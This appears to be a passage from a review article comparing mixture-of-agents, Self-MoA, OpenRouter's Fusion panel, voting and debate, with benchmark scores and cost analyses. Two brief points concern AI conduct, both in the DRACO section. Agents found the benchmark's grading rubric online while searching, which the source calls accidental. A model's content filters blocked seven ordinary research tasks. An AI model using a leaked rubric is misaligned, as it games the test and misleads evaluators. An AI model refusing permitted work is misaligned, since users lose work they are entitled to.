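Self-MoA beat every mixture on every test, though by only 0.11 points on MMLU. On CRUX and MATH, all thirteen mixtures scored below even a single answer from the specialist, which took a seventh as many calls.

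The aggregator was partly responsible. Qwen2-7B is weak at code and mathematics, and on MATH it scored lower when aggregating six samples from Qwen2-Math than Qwen2-Math scored alone. Using Qwen2-Math to aggregate its own samples removed this loss, but the score was only 0.23 points above that of a single answer, with only three samples fitting into the prompt. If someone already knows which model is best at mathematics, these results support using that model more than they support aggregating its answers.

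Knowing which model is best is a substantial advantage. Li and colleagues chose the specialists by their scores on the same benchmarks used in the evaluation, whereas a user would have to estimate those scores from other questions. A small trial would have identified the same specialists on CRUX and MATH, where the best model led the second-best by 13 to 16 points, but choosing among models with similar scores would be harder.

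### A combined task built to favour mixing

Li and colleagues then removed that advantage by pooling the three tests in equal parts without telling the system which test a question came from, so no single model could be the specialist for every question. They scored each system by its average over the three tests and gave Self-MoA six samples from DeepSeek-Coder, which had the highest average of the three models.

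Self-MoA scored 59.69%. Two of the thirteen mixtures beat it, both combining DeepSeek-Coder with Qwen2-Math. Four DeepSeek-Coder samples and two Qwen2-Math samples scored 59.86%, 0.17 points ahead, and three of each scored 60.04%, 0.35 points ahead. Both leads are smaller than the sampling error, which is at least half a point for an average over tests of this size. When Li and colleagues gave less weight to CRUX, where scores varied most, the leads grew to 0.59 and 0.71 points, which is still small given that the conditions were chosen to favour mixing.

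Much of Self-MoA's score came from having more attempts. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2-7B, neither of which specializes in mathematics, each solved about 54% of the MATH problems alone, but Qwen2-7B reached 63.08% when it aggregated six samples from DeepSeek-Coder.

Sending each question to the right specialist would have worked better than any mixture tested. With Qwen2-7B still aggregating, six samples from the best model for each test averaged 62.73%, 2.7 points above the best mixture. In the paper's headline result, an advantage of 3.8 points, the specialist also aggregates, so that figure includes the benefit of a better aggregator.

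### Measuring quality and diversity

To measure the effect of variety, Li and colleagues ran more than 200 configurations, about 70 on each test. They varied the mixture of models and the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. They measured the quality of a set of proposers by average accuracy. For example, six samples from Qwen2-7B average 66.16 on MMLU, and replacing two of them with samples from DeepSeek-Coder lowers the average to 64.41.

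They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted from a measure of biodiversity in *The Vendi Score*. It is the effective number of different items in a collection. Six answers score 1 if they are identical, 6 if they have nothing in common, and 2 if they are three copies each of two completely different answers.

Most answers are partly alike, so the calculation starts from a similarity function that rates each pair from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). These ratings fill an $n \times n$ table $K$, where $n$ is the number of answers. If $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

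$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The eigenvalues show how much of the collection's variety lies along each independent direction. They add up to 1, and the formula uses them like the shares of different species in a population. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a Vendi score of about 1.75. Li and colleagues calculated the score for the six candidates on each question and averaged it over the test.

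### What a weaker but different model costs

They then fitted a straight-line relationship for each test,

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma,$$

where $t$ is the accuracy of the final answers, $q$ is quality and $d$ is diversity. They rescaled quality and diversity so that one unit of each is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation among the configurations on that test. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ therefore give the change in final accuracy, in percentage points, for typical changes in quality and in diversity.

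| Test | Quality, α | Diversity, β | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.558 | 1.841 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.548 | 1.421 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.719 | 2.839 | 76% |

Both coefficients are positive on every test, so at a fixed quality, more diverse candidates were associated with better final answers. But quality mattered more. To offset a drop in quality of one standard deviation, diversity has to rise by 1.4 standard deviations on MMLU, 1.7 on MATH and 3.2 on CRUX.

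Suppose someone replaces two samples from a strong model with two from a weaker but different one. If quality falls by half a standard deviation and diversity rises by half, the predicted change on MATH is

$$4.719 \times (-0.5) + 2.839 \times 0.5 = -0.94$$

points. The same change costs 0.36 points on MMLU and 1.56 on CRUX. If the new model is different enough to raise diversity by a full standard deviation, the swap gains 0.56 points on MMLU and 0.48 on MATH, but still loses 0.85 on CRUX. Weaker models can therefore be worth including if they add enough variety, but the required amount depends heavily on the task.

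These are averages over configurations built from the same three models, and individual swaps can have quite different effects. Replacing two of the six specialist samples with samples from the second-best model lowered quality by about five points on both CRUX and MATH, but the final score fell by 5.25 points on CRUX (from 50.75% to 45.50%) and by only 0.80 points on MATH.

The CRUX scores also show that the average accuracy of the candidate answers doesn't fully determine the final score. Qwen2-Math was worse at CRUX than Qwen2-7B, but combining it with DeepSeek-Coder gave better results at all three ratios tested. An even split of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2-Math scored 47.00%, compared with 42.88% for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2-7B. One possible reason is that Qwen2-7B was also the aggregator, and a model may be prone to accept the same mistakes it makes when proposing.

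When Li and colleagues measured quality in a way that gives more weight to proposers close to the best one, the share of variation explained in the MMLU results rose to about 90%. This suggests that a capable aggregator relies more on the stronger candidates, so adding a weak proposer does less harm than the drop in average quality implies. The same measure improved the fit less on CRUX and made it slightly worse on MATH. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-7B wasn't good enough at mathematics to make use of the stronger candidates.

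Later results also show that weak proposers can lower accuracy. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), a system with three 70-billion-parameter proposers scored 70.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A system with two additional 8-billion-parameter proposers scored 67.5%. It also had four layers instead of two, so the small models may not account for the whole difference, but the extra computation evidently didn't help.

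### The sequential version

An aggregator's input must fit in its context window, so the Gemma models received four samples instead of six. Long lists of candidates are also harder to combine. Li and colleagues therefore designed a sequential version, Self-MoA-Seq, that combines the samples a few at a time.

The aggregator combines an initial group of candidates into a draft answer. At each later step it receives three copies of the current draft and three new samples. It writes a new draft, discards the samples, and moves on to the next three. Repeating the draft biases the aggregator towards keeping it, so three new samples don't easily displace an answer based on many earlier ones. The prompt never contains more than six candidates, however many samples are used.

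Each step in this design has to wait for the one before it, whereas ordinary Self-MoA aggregates once. The bias towards the current draft presumably also makes an early mistake harder to correct, even when the new samples contain the correct answer.

Li and colleagues compared the sequential and ordinary versions of Self-MoA on MMLU and CRUX, using 6 to 30 samples. The sequential version performed as well as the ordinary one or slightly better, and both clearly beat a single answer. But adding samples sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and no number of samples was consistently best. They expected diminishing returns, because new samples from one model increasingly resemble its earlier ones.

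They also tried adding samples from a second model after the aggregator had processed 30 samples from Qwen2-7B on MMLU. Samples from Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as accurate as Qwen2-7B, raised accuracy by around 2 points. Samples from DeepSeek-Coder, which is about 5 points less accurate, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

### When mixing helps

Li and colleagues conclude that mixing can help when the models are about equally good overall and their answers differ substantially. Their own evidence for this is limited. The increase from adding Llama looks like a benefit of variety, but another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation. With Qwen2-7B aggregating on MMLU, they compared three sets of proposals:

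| Six proposals from | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 69.01% |
| Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three each | 70.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.27% |

Llama scored only 0.24 points higher than Qwen2-7B on its own, but more than 2 points higher as a proposer. Switching entirely to Llama would therefore have raised the score about as much as adding it did in the sequential experiment. The even mix did score 0.6 points above the midpoint between the two single-model sets, so variety may have contributed a little.

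Later studies give more support to mixing under some conditions. In 2026, Chen found that a mix of models did slightly better than repeated samples from one model when the models were matched in accuracy. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that mixed groups beat the same number of agents running the best single model on a test of formal logic. Those groups voted or debated instead of passing their answers to one aggregator, so their advantage may not carry over to mixture-of-agents.

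Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the value of mixing depends on how well the system can choose among the candidates. They define a selector's quality as 0 if it picks at random and 1 if it always picks the best candidate. Let $B$ be the quality of the best single model's answers, $M$ the average quality of the mix's candidates, and $O$ the average quality of the best candidate in each set. If choosing among repeated samples of one model gains nothing, the mix wins when the selector's quality is above

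$$s^* = \frac{B - M}{O - M}.$$

If $B$ is 76, $M$ is 70 and $O$ is 90, the threshold is 0.3. The mix helps if the selector achieves more than 30% of the possible improvement over random choice, and hurts if it achieves less.

They tested this on 42 tasks, using a single answer from Claude Opus as the baseline. When AI judges picked the best candidate, a mixed team had a win rate of 81% against the baseline, while a team of Opus copies had 51%. When a model instead combined the mixed team's candidates into one answer, the win rate was 18%. However, some of the same judging was used both to choose the answers and to score them, which favours selection. Independent judges agreed on the direction, but the effects they found were less than half as large.

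The assumption that repeated samples give a selector nothing to choose between also doesn't hold everywhere. Maryanskyy and colleagues base it on the independent judges' ratings, which were ties in all 756 comparisons of the Opus copies' answers. But Brown and colleagues found that repeated samples on mathematics and programming tasks often include both right and wrong answers. A good selector can then pick a right one.

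They suggest that Li and colleagues found mixing harmful because their aggregator synthesised answers instead of selecting one. The universal self-consistency results count against this, since that method selects the most consistent answer and the mix still lost by 6.4 points. But the most consistent answer isn't always the best, and six models of very unequal strength are a hard case for that method. A better judge might have recovered more from the mix.

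### Varied wording and independent errors

None of these experiments measured whether the proposers made independent errors. The Vendi score depends entirely on the similarity function, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a separate measure of quality. Six solutions to the gem problem could differ in wording and steps but all arrive at 225. A function that compares text would rate them as diverse, although as evidence they amount to a single wrong answer. It would rate six short solutions as nearly identical if they differed only in their final number, even if one of them were right.

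The Vendi score and the effective number of votes are both effective numbers, but the Vendi score measures how different the texts are, while the effective number of votes depends on how often the voters are wrong together. Raising the temperature can increase the Vendi score without increasing the effective number of votes much, because a model can word the same wrong answer in many ways. The regression can't separate useful variety from mere differences in wording, so its diversity coefficient is an average over both.

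In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents, built on newer models, that write and review code, screen job applicants or review scientific papers. Running a team again with different random seeds produced only surface-level variation. Using different models didn't solve the problem either, because models from different families often had the same blind spots. Coding teams produced fewer security flaws overall, but their shared errors made some flaws more common. The agents read one another's work over several rounds, which makes their opinions more alike, so the results don't show how similar their answers would have been if they had worked separately.

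The models in the Self-MoA experiments all date from 2024, and most are small by current standards. They also differed widely in strength, and the best scored almost 22 points higher than the worst on CRUX. Mixing current models of similar strength would lower the average quality much less, so the 2024 results probably overstate the harm from mixing them. A 2026 test of OpenRouter's commercial panel provided a more current comparison because it included Claude Opus 4.8 paired with itself.

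## OpenRouter Fusion: a commercial panel tested against one model paired with itself

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models through one interface, introduced a panel product called Model Fusion in May 2026. By June it had shortened the name to Fusion and published new tests. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas reports that panels beat individual models on a set of research tasks and takes this as evidence that model diversity helps. But in one test, a panel that paired Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with itself achieved most of the same gain.

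### From parallel reports to one answer

OpenRouter's documentation, *Fusion*, describes a tool that a model can call when it receives a user's request. The tool sends the question to a panel of one to eight models, which work in parallel. Each can search the web and open pages, taking up to eight such steps by default. A judge model with the same web access then reads all the reports and fills in five lists: points that all or most models agree on, contradictions, points that only some models covered, insights from a single model, and topics that no model addressed. The model that called the tool receives these lists and the full reports, then writes the answer.

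Suppose a user asks which contracts an engineering firm has won on a large construction project. Two reports might agree on one contract and give different values for a second, while only one mentions a third. The judge would list the first as consensus, the second as a contradiction and the third as a unique insight. It might add, as a blind spot, that neither report addresses whether the client later cancelled any of them.

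The 2024 aggregation prompt had one model evaluate the answers and write the reply in a single step. Fusion separates the two jobs, and its judge can look up a figure when the reports disagree. Fusion's writer also receives a record of which model took which position, which the 2024 prompt did not provide. If the judge fails, the writer works from the reports alone, which is close to a two-layer mixture-of-agents. The judge treats agreement as "higher-confidence consensus", which is justified only to the extent that the models' errors are independent.

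### What DRACO measures

Thomas tested Fusion on DRACO, a benchmark that the AI search company Perplexity built from its own users' requests. According to *DRACO* (2026), Perplexity sampled 1,000 difficult requests, used a language model to remove personal details and make the requests more specific, and ended up with 100 tasks in ten fields, including finance, law and medicine. One task is to analyze industrial automation in Saudi Arabia, including the market size, the number of robots per 10,000 workers, the contracts that Siemens and ABB have won on two named projects, and advice for a sales representative.

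Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task with the help of a language model, about 39 on average. Roughly half check specific facts, and the rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and citations. An AI judge decides whether the report meets each criterion. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the report meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i m_i w_i}{\sum_i \max(0, w_i)}\right).$$

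Some criteria describe errors and have negative weights. If the positive weights add up to 200 points, a report that earns 130 points but contains an error worth −10 scores 60%. The penalty for dangerous medical advice can be as high as 500 points, which would reduce that report's score to zero.

Thomas argues that these penalties make it hard to raise a score by being verbose. Their protection is limited, since 415 of the 3,934 criteria are negative and the average task has 0.4 negative criteria for factual accuracy. A report that adds a false claim usually loses no points unless the rubric lists that error. But length alone doesn't earn a high score. In Perplexity's own tests, OpenAI's o3 research system wrote almost three times as much as the best system and scored 18 points lower.

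### Scores and cost

Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel in the June results.

| Models | DRACO score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 + GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8 + Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Kimi K2.6 + DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
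| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 43.1% |

The top panel beat Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, by 3.7 points. Fable 5's content filters blocked seven tasks, so its results cover only 93, and comparing them with the other results is risky. For example, the panel of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.6% on all 100 tasks. Its score on the same 93 would be 69.7%, higher than the top panel's, if it averaged 40% on the seven blocked tasks, but 65.9% if it averaged 90% on them.

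The panel of three cheaper models came within a point of Fable 5 at half the cost. It beat its strongest member, DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 4.4 points, though some of that gain may come from Opus 4.8 writing the answer. The benefit looked much larger in the May version of the post, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026). In that version, the same three models scored 63.8% as a panel, with Gemini 3 Flash writing the answer, while the best of them scored 42.0% alone. By June, DeepSeek's solo score had risen from 40.6% to 60.3% and Kimi's from 27.3% to 53.7%, but the panel's score had risen by less than a point.

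Thomas doesn't explain the change. The May tests had no code execution, but in June Thomas gave every model a command line, which may have helped. The panel's apparent advantage over its best member fell from 21.8 points to 4.4, mainly because the single models did better.

A Fusion request costs the sum of all its model calls, according to the product page for OpenRouter's *Fusion*. Thomas says a call to Fusion often takes two to three times as long as a standard one. In a Hacker News discussion started by tdchaitanya (2026), a user who ran a quick test found Fusion seven times slower and four times as expensive as calling a single model. Another user read OpenRouter's cost chart as showing that the Opus pair cost about twice as much as Fable 5, which scored almost the same on its own.

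### Three quarters from synthesis?

Thomas attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the gain to the synthesis step and puts no number on it. The often-quoted split of three quarters for synthesis and one quarter for diversity can be worked out from three scores in the table. Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% alone. Pairing it with itself added 6.7 points, and replacing one of the two copies with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1, for a total gain of 8.8. The shares are therefore

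$$\frac{6.7}{8.8} \approx 76\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2.1}{8.8} \approx 24\%.$$

With the three-model panel as the endpoint, the first share falls to 71%.

The arithmetic is right, but the labels are doubtful because GPT-5.5 alone scored 1.2 points higher than Opus 4.8 alone. The mixed pair may have gained some of the 2.1 points because its second report was better, not because it differed more from the first. The Self-MoA experiments suggest that two GPT-5.5 reports, with Opus 4.8 writing the answer, might have scored as high as the mixed pair.

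Attributing the other 6.7 points to "synthesis" is even harder to justify, because the Opus pair also did more research. At the default limits, one run can take up to eight search steps, while two runs and a judge can take up to 24. Thomas points out that running the same prompt twice leads to different tool calls and sources, which gives the writer more evidence. Thomas also suspects that Opus 4.8 alone would have scored higher with a larger tool budget. The models' reasoning effort could matter too, but the post doesn't report it, as a commenter on Hacker News noted.

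A second search is especially useful when a rubric has dozens of separate criteria, because each report can supply facts that the other missed. For a rough estimate, we can ignore penalties and treat the score as the share of the rubric that a report satisfies, which means a single Opus report missed 41.2%. If two Opus reports missed criteria independently, 17% of the rubric (0.412 × 0.412) would be missing from both, and an answer that kept everything they found would score 83%. The pair scored 65.5%. Either the two reports mostly missed the same things, or the final answer left out much of what they had found. We can't tell which from the published scores.

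A few more runs would have separated the possible causes.

| Configuration | Score | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% | Starting point |
| Opus 4.8 alone, twice the budget | Not reported | Benefit of more research in one run |
| One Opus 4.8 report, then judge and writer | Not reported | Benefit of reviewing and rewriting |
| Opus 4.8 + Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | Benefit of a second report |
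| GPT-5.5 + GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 writing | Not reported | Benefit of GPT-5.5's reports without mixing |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | 67.6% | Benefit of mixing |

Fusion already accepts a panel of one model, so the review-and-rewrite test would have needed no new software. Judging and rewriting a single report might recover most of the 6.7 points or almost none.

### The TrustedRouter rerun

TrustedRouter, which also sells access to models, repeated much of the test and published its code, prompts and graded answers. Its *New SOTA* (2026) reports a score of 70.6% for a panel of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

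| System | TrustedRouter | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Five-model panel, Opus 4.8 writing | 70.6% | – |
| Five-model panel, GPT-5.5 writing | 62.2% | – |
| Three cheaper models, Opus 4.8 writing | 62.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 50.1% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 47.4% | 45.4% |
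| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 41.1% | 43.1% |

TrustedRouter presents 70.6% as a new record, 1.6 points above OpenRouter's best panel. That lead is too small to mean much across two test setups whose scores for the same single models differ by just over two points on average, especially as TrustedRouter graded each answer only once. The better evidence is within TrustedRouter's own results, where the five-model panel beat the best single model by 7.6 points. OpenRouter's mixed pair beat GPT-5.5 by the same margin.

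The gain attributed to diversity in the three-quarters calculation is also about two points. If the real gap between the mixed pair and the Opus pair were anywhere from zero to four points, with the other 6.7 points unchanged, the share credited to synthesis would range from 100% down to 63%. TrustedRouter reports no rerun of the Opus pair, so its results can't narrow this range. It credits the panel's success to models that "fail in different places", but it doesn't compare a panel of different models with an equally large panel of one model.

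Changing the model that wrote the final answer made a much larger difference. With the same five reports and judge analysis, GPT-5.5 scored 8.4 points lower than Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had scored higher than Opus 4.8 when each worked alone, but it did slightly worse with the five reports than when it did the research itself. In the 2024 experiment, WizardLM showed the same mismatch between producing answers and combining them. The benefit of synthesis therefore depends on which model does it, and the figure of three quarters applies, at best, to Opus 4.8.

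### The grader and the leaked rubric

Both companies used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Thomas also did a check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but doesn't give the scores. Perplexity's tests suggest that another judge could change the gains considerably. Its research system, running on Opus 4.6, beat the same model alone by 10.7 points when Gemini 3 Pro graded the answers, by 7.7 with GPT-5.2 and by 5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *DRACO* paper describes the order of the systems as stable across judges, which is true of the top four, but OpenAI's o3 system beat Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with the Gemini judge and lost by 9.3 with the Claude judge. A figure such as "three quarters" is especially sensitive to the choice of judge because it is a ratio of two gaps.

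The models in OpenRouter's tests also found the grading rubric online while searching. Thomas attributes this to coincidental search terms, not deliberate cheating. OpenRouter then blocked the sites hosting the rubric, and all the June results come from runs after the block. TrustedRouter used a similar block and says that none of its published runs opened the benchmark's own pages. However, a blocklist covers only known copies, and a panel runs more searches than a single model, which gives it more chances to find a copy that isn't blocked.

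OpenRouter earns money from Fusion and chose which comparisons to publish. To its credit, it included the Opus pair, which weakens its own case for diversity. Other companies have adopted the idea without settling whether diversity helps. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes an open-source version of the same steps, but cites OpenRouter's scores instead of testing them.

LiteLLM's *Model Fusion*, from another vendor, tested a panel on 21 Terminal-Bench tasks, each scored as solved or not. The panel solved 14 tasks for $91.64, while Fable 5 alone solved 9 for $67.13. This comparison also gave Fable 5 only one attempt per task, but two attempts at each would have cost about $134, more than the panel cost.

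## Synthesis, debate and voting compared at equal computing cost

A panel that makes several attempts has an advantage over a model that makes one, so it is fairer to compare the panel with other methods given the same computing budget. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Florian Wunderlich and colleagues at the University of Göttingen made that comparison for self-consistency, debate, mixture-of-agents and self-refinement (in which a model revises its own answer). Mixture-of-agents did best, but its lead over a plain vote was small, and other experiments have found a smaller lead or none.

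### How to count the cost

The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Every role used the same model, so all the mixture-of-agents systems were Self-MoA, and none of their gains came from mixing different models.

Wunderlich and colleagues measured cost as estimated running time. A chip running a language model has to do arithmetic and also load the model's weights from memory, and the slower of the two sets the pace. When the model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens (words or parts of words) together and loads the weights once. When it writes, it has to load them again for every token. For one call, the estimate is

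$$t = \max\left(\frac{2PT_{\text{in}}}{F},\ \frac{Pp}{BM}\right) + \max\left(\frac{2PT_{\text{out}}}{F},\ \frac{T_{\text{out}}Pp}{BM}\right).$$

The first part is the time for reading $T_{\text{in}}$ tokens, and the second part is the time for writing $T_{\text{out}}$ tokens. $P$ is the number of parameters in the model, $p$ is the number of bytes each parameter takes up, and $B$ is the number of requests the chips handle together. $F$ is the chips' combined arithmetic speed, and $M$ is their combined speed in loading data from memory.

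On the hardware Wunderlich and colleagues assumed, reading a token takes about 0.014 milliseconds and writing one takes about 0.176, or 12.5 times as long. Suppose a question has 150 tokens and each answer has 400. A fresh answer then takes about 72 milliseconds. An aggregator that also reads five candidate answers takes about 100, or 1.4 times as long, but it processes 4.6 times as many tokens. The choice between measuring time and counting tokens therefore matters a lot for methods like debate and mixture-of-agents, where models read a lot.

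### Results on the Pareto front

Wunderlich and colleagues plotted each configuration's accuracy against its cost and drew the Pareto front. A configuration is off the front if another is more accurate at the same or lower cost, or equally accurate at lower cost. The table gives the best result for voting and for debate, with two mixture-of-agents systems and a single answer for comparison.

| Configuration | Model calls | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
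|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 64.3% |
| Mixture-of-agents, 3 proposers, 2 layers | 4 | 70.1% |
| Debate, 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Mixture-of-agents, 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

The largest mixture-of-agents system gained 7.1 points over a single answer, using about twenty times as much computation. It beat self-consistency by 2.7 points, and debate beat self-consistency by 1.3. These last two figures are differences between each method's best score under the same compute limit, although Wunderlich and colleagues describe them as gains at an equal budget. The four-call system's results are stronger evidence for synthesis, because it beat the ten-sample vote by 1.4 points with fewer than half as many calls and achieved most of the sixteen-call system's gain.

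These margins are small for a test of 1,000 questions, where each score is uncertain by about three points either way. Mixture-of-agents also had two settings to vary, while self-consistency had one, so luck is more likely to have raised its best score. Wunderlich and colleagues rely instead on the overall pattern, which was similar for neighbouring configurations, for a smaller model, and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

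Self-refinement scored below a single answer at every setting, even though it used more computing. One likely reason, given by Chen, Prasad and colleagues in *MAgICoRe*, is that revising every answer leads a model to change answers that were already right. A computing budget of three single answers or less is too small for a useful mixture-of-agents system, and Wunderlich and colleagues recommend a vote instead.

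### Why voting levels off

Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples. As the number of samples grows, a vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so further samples rarely change the result. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote among three samples will sometimes pick the right answer by luck, but a vote among a hundred will almost always pick the wrong one.

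Debate and mixture-of-agents can get past this point because later calls include the earlier answers in their prompts. A model that rarely finds the right solution may still recognise it when another sample contains it. This should help most on hard questions, where the right answer is usually in the minority.

To test the effect of difficulty, Wunderlich and colleagues had the model answer each question 20 times and sorted the questions by how often it was right. They averaged the results of all configurations that used 15 to 20 times as much computation as a single answer. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions, from 53.0% to 61.5% on medium ones, and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. The averages include every method, so we can't tell how much of the gain on hard questions came from reading other answers.

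### More answers than rounds

A computing budget can go toward more answers written in parallel or more rounds of reading and rewriting. In debate, accuracy rose as the number of agents increased to four, then fell. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more. For every benchmark and model Wunderlich and colleagues used, the best debate score came from just two rounds. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate could do worse than a majority vote, and that accuracy could keep falling as the debate went on.

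The best mixture-of-agents configurations on MMLU-Pro had one more proposer than layers, counting the final aggregator as a layer: three proposers with two layers, four with three, and five with four. On BBH, and with the smaller model on MMLU-Pro, two of those three configurations were on the Pareto front. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore advise using more parallel answers than rounds of aggregation. This advice seems sound, but the evidence for a difference of exactly one comes from very few configurations.

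Extra rounds do less harm in mixture-of-agents than in debate, perhaps because the prompts stay about the same length. Each layer in mixture-of-agents reads only the answers from the layer before it, whereas debating agents keep the earlier discussion in their prompts, which grow with every round. But both methods have the same basic limitation, because a new round mostly reworks earlier attempts, while a new parallel sample is a separate attempt at the question.

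### Smaller gains elsewhere

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with mixture-of-agents using four open models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each method used twelve generations per question. For the vote, each model wrote three answers separately. For mixture-of-agents, the four models worked in three layers.

| Test | Vote | Mixture-of-agents |
|---|---|---|
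| Graduate-level science | 57.2% | 63.1% |
| Clinical cases | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Murder mysteries | 66.7% | 72.1% |
| Formal logic | 85.4% | 86.2% |
| Assigning people to tasks in a story | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| US tax law | 85.9% | 84.3% |
| Tracking objects in a story | 52.0% | 47.1% |
| All questions | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Tokens per question | 15,800 | 31,600 |

Mixture-of-agents gained more than five points on three tests and lost almost five on another. Its overall lead was 1.3 points, less than the 1.7-point standard deviation of its score across three runs. A debate method scored 69.5%, also using about twice as many tokens as the vote.

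The vote might have closed part of the gap if it had used as many tokens. In a separate run, its accuracy rose from 67.4% with four answers to 68.3% with eight and 68.9% with twelve, so it hadn't quite levelled off. But many of the extra tokens in mixture-of-agents were candidate answers that later layers had to read, and the Göttingen formula gives reading a low weight. Mixture-of-agents would be more attractive to someone who pays mainly for running time than to someone who pays the same price for every token.

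On grade-school mathematics, voting did as well as an adaptive mixture-of-agents system. The system, which Gupta and Akash describe in *Compute-Aware Mixture-of-Agents*, checks how far the models agree on each question, then decides whether to continue aggregating and which models to call. With two 3-billion-parameter models, it scored 85.0% on GSM8K, five points better than one fixed round of aggregation, using 1.4 times as many tokens. A vote among four samples also scored 85.0%.

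Two other sets of models gave worse results. With three copies of Llama-3.2-3B, one fixed round already scored 92%, and the adaptive system scored 8 points lower. Adding a smaller model, Gemma2-2B, to a mixed set made the combined answers worse. The adaptive system reduced this effect, scoring 13.3 points higher than the fixed round, but Gupta and Akash don't count this as a win like the one with two models.

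The check was good at finding hard questions, but the extra rounds of aggregation usually didn't solve them. Across the three sets of models, the system was right on 89% to 100% of the questions where it stopped after one round, and on 0% to 40% of those where it used its whole budget.

### Recovering a correct minority answer

A majority vote can choose the wrong answer even when some of the solutions are right. One tax-law question from Parulekar and colleagues asks whether Alice is related to Bob under a statute that covers "a son or daughter of a brother or sister of the taxpayer". Bob is the taxpayer and Alice is his brother's daughter, so the answer is yes. Eight of the twelve solutions took Alice to be the taxpayer and answered no, because Bob is her uncle. The other four answered yes.

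The vote returns the wrong answer by eight to four. But the two groups differ only on who the taxpayer is, and an aggregator that reads the solutions could check that step against the question. It only needs to determine which of the two readings is right, not solve the whole problem better than the eight did.

Parulekar and colleagues built a method that uses some of this information. It merges matching steps from the twelve solutions into one graph, then favors the answer whose steps have the most support. When the vote was tied, this method was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers. Over all 4,857 trials, it corrected 110 of the vote's errors but replaced 91 of its correct answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 0.4 percentage points. Counting support is a poor way to recover a correct minority answer like the one in Alice's case, because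 a misreading that most of the models share can also have well-supported steps.

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, go further by having an aggregator read the full reasoning behind every answer. In their system, Self-Consistent Mixture of Agents, one model answers several rewordings of the same question. The aggregator then writes a new solution, even when all the answers agree. A safeguard anchors the new solution to the majority answer, with a mathematical guarantee that this step won't make the results worse.

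The paper reports that the aggregator's useful corrections consistently outnumbered its harmful ones. Rewording the questions did not make the model's errors more independent or raise the limit on what a vote could achieve. The paper attributes the gain to correct intermediate steps, which the aggregator can take from solutions that a vote would discard. A single model given reworded questions also beat pools of different models.

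The system scored 73.2% on 198 graduate-level science questions and 91.1% on 90 competition mathematics problems. These scores alone don't measure the benefit of synthesis, because they depend on the underlying model as well as the method.

Fadnavis and colleagues also report that the aggregator could recover the right solution when every answer agreed on a wrong one. In some of these cases, the aggregator may have just solved the problem anew. Farmanfarmaian tested this possibility by also having the model start from scratch.

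### Overturning a correct majority

An aggregator that can side with a minority can also side with the wrong one. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, aggregation beat voting by 51.6 points when exactly one of four candidates was correct, but lost by 7.3 points when two or more were. If we leave aside questions with no correct candidate, aggregation comes out ahead overall when there is at least one question of the first kind for about every seven of the second. The experiment was small, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why synthesis adds little on easy questions, where most of the candidates are already right.

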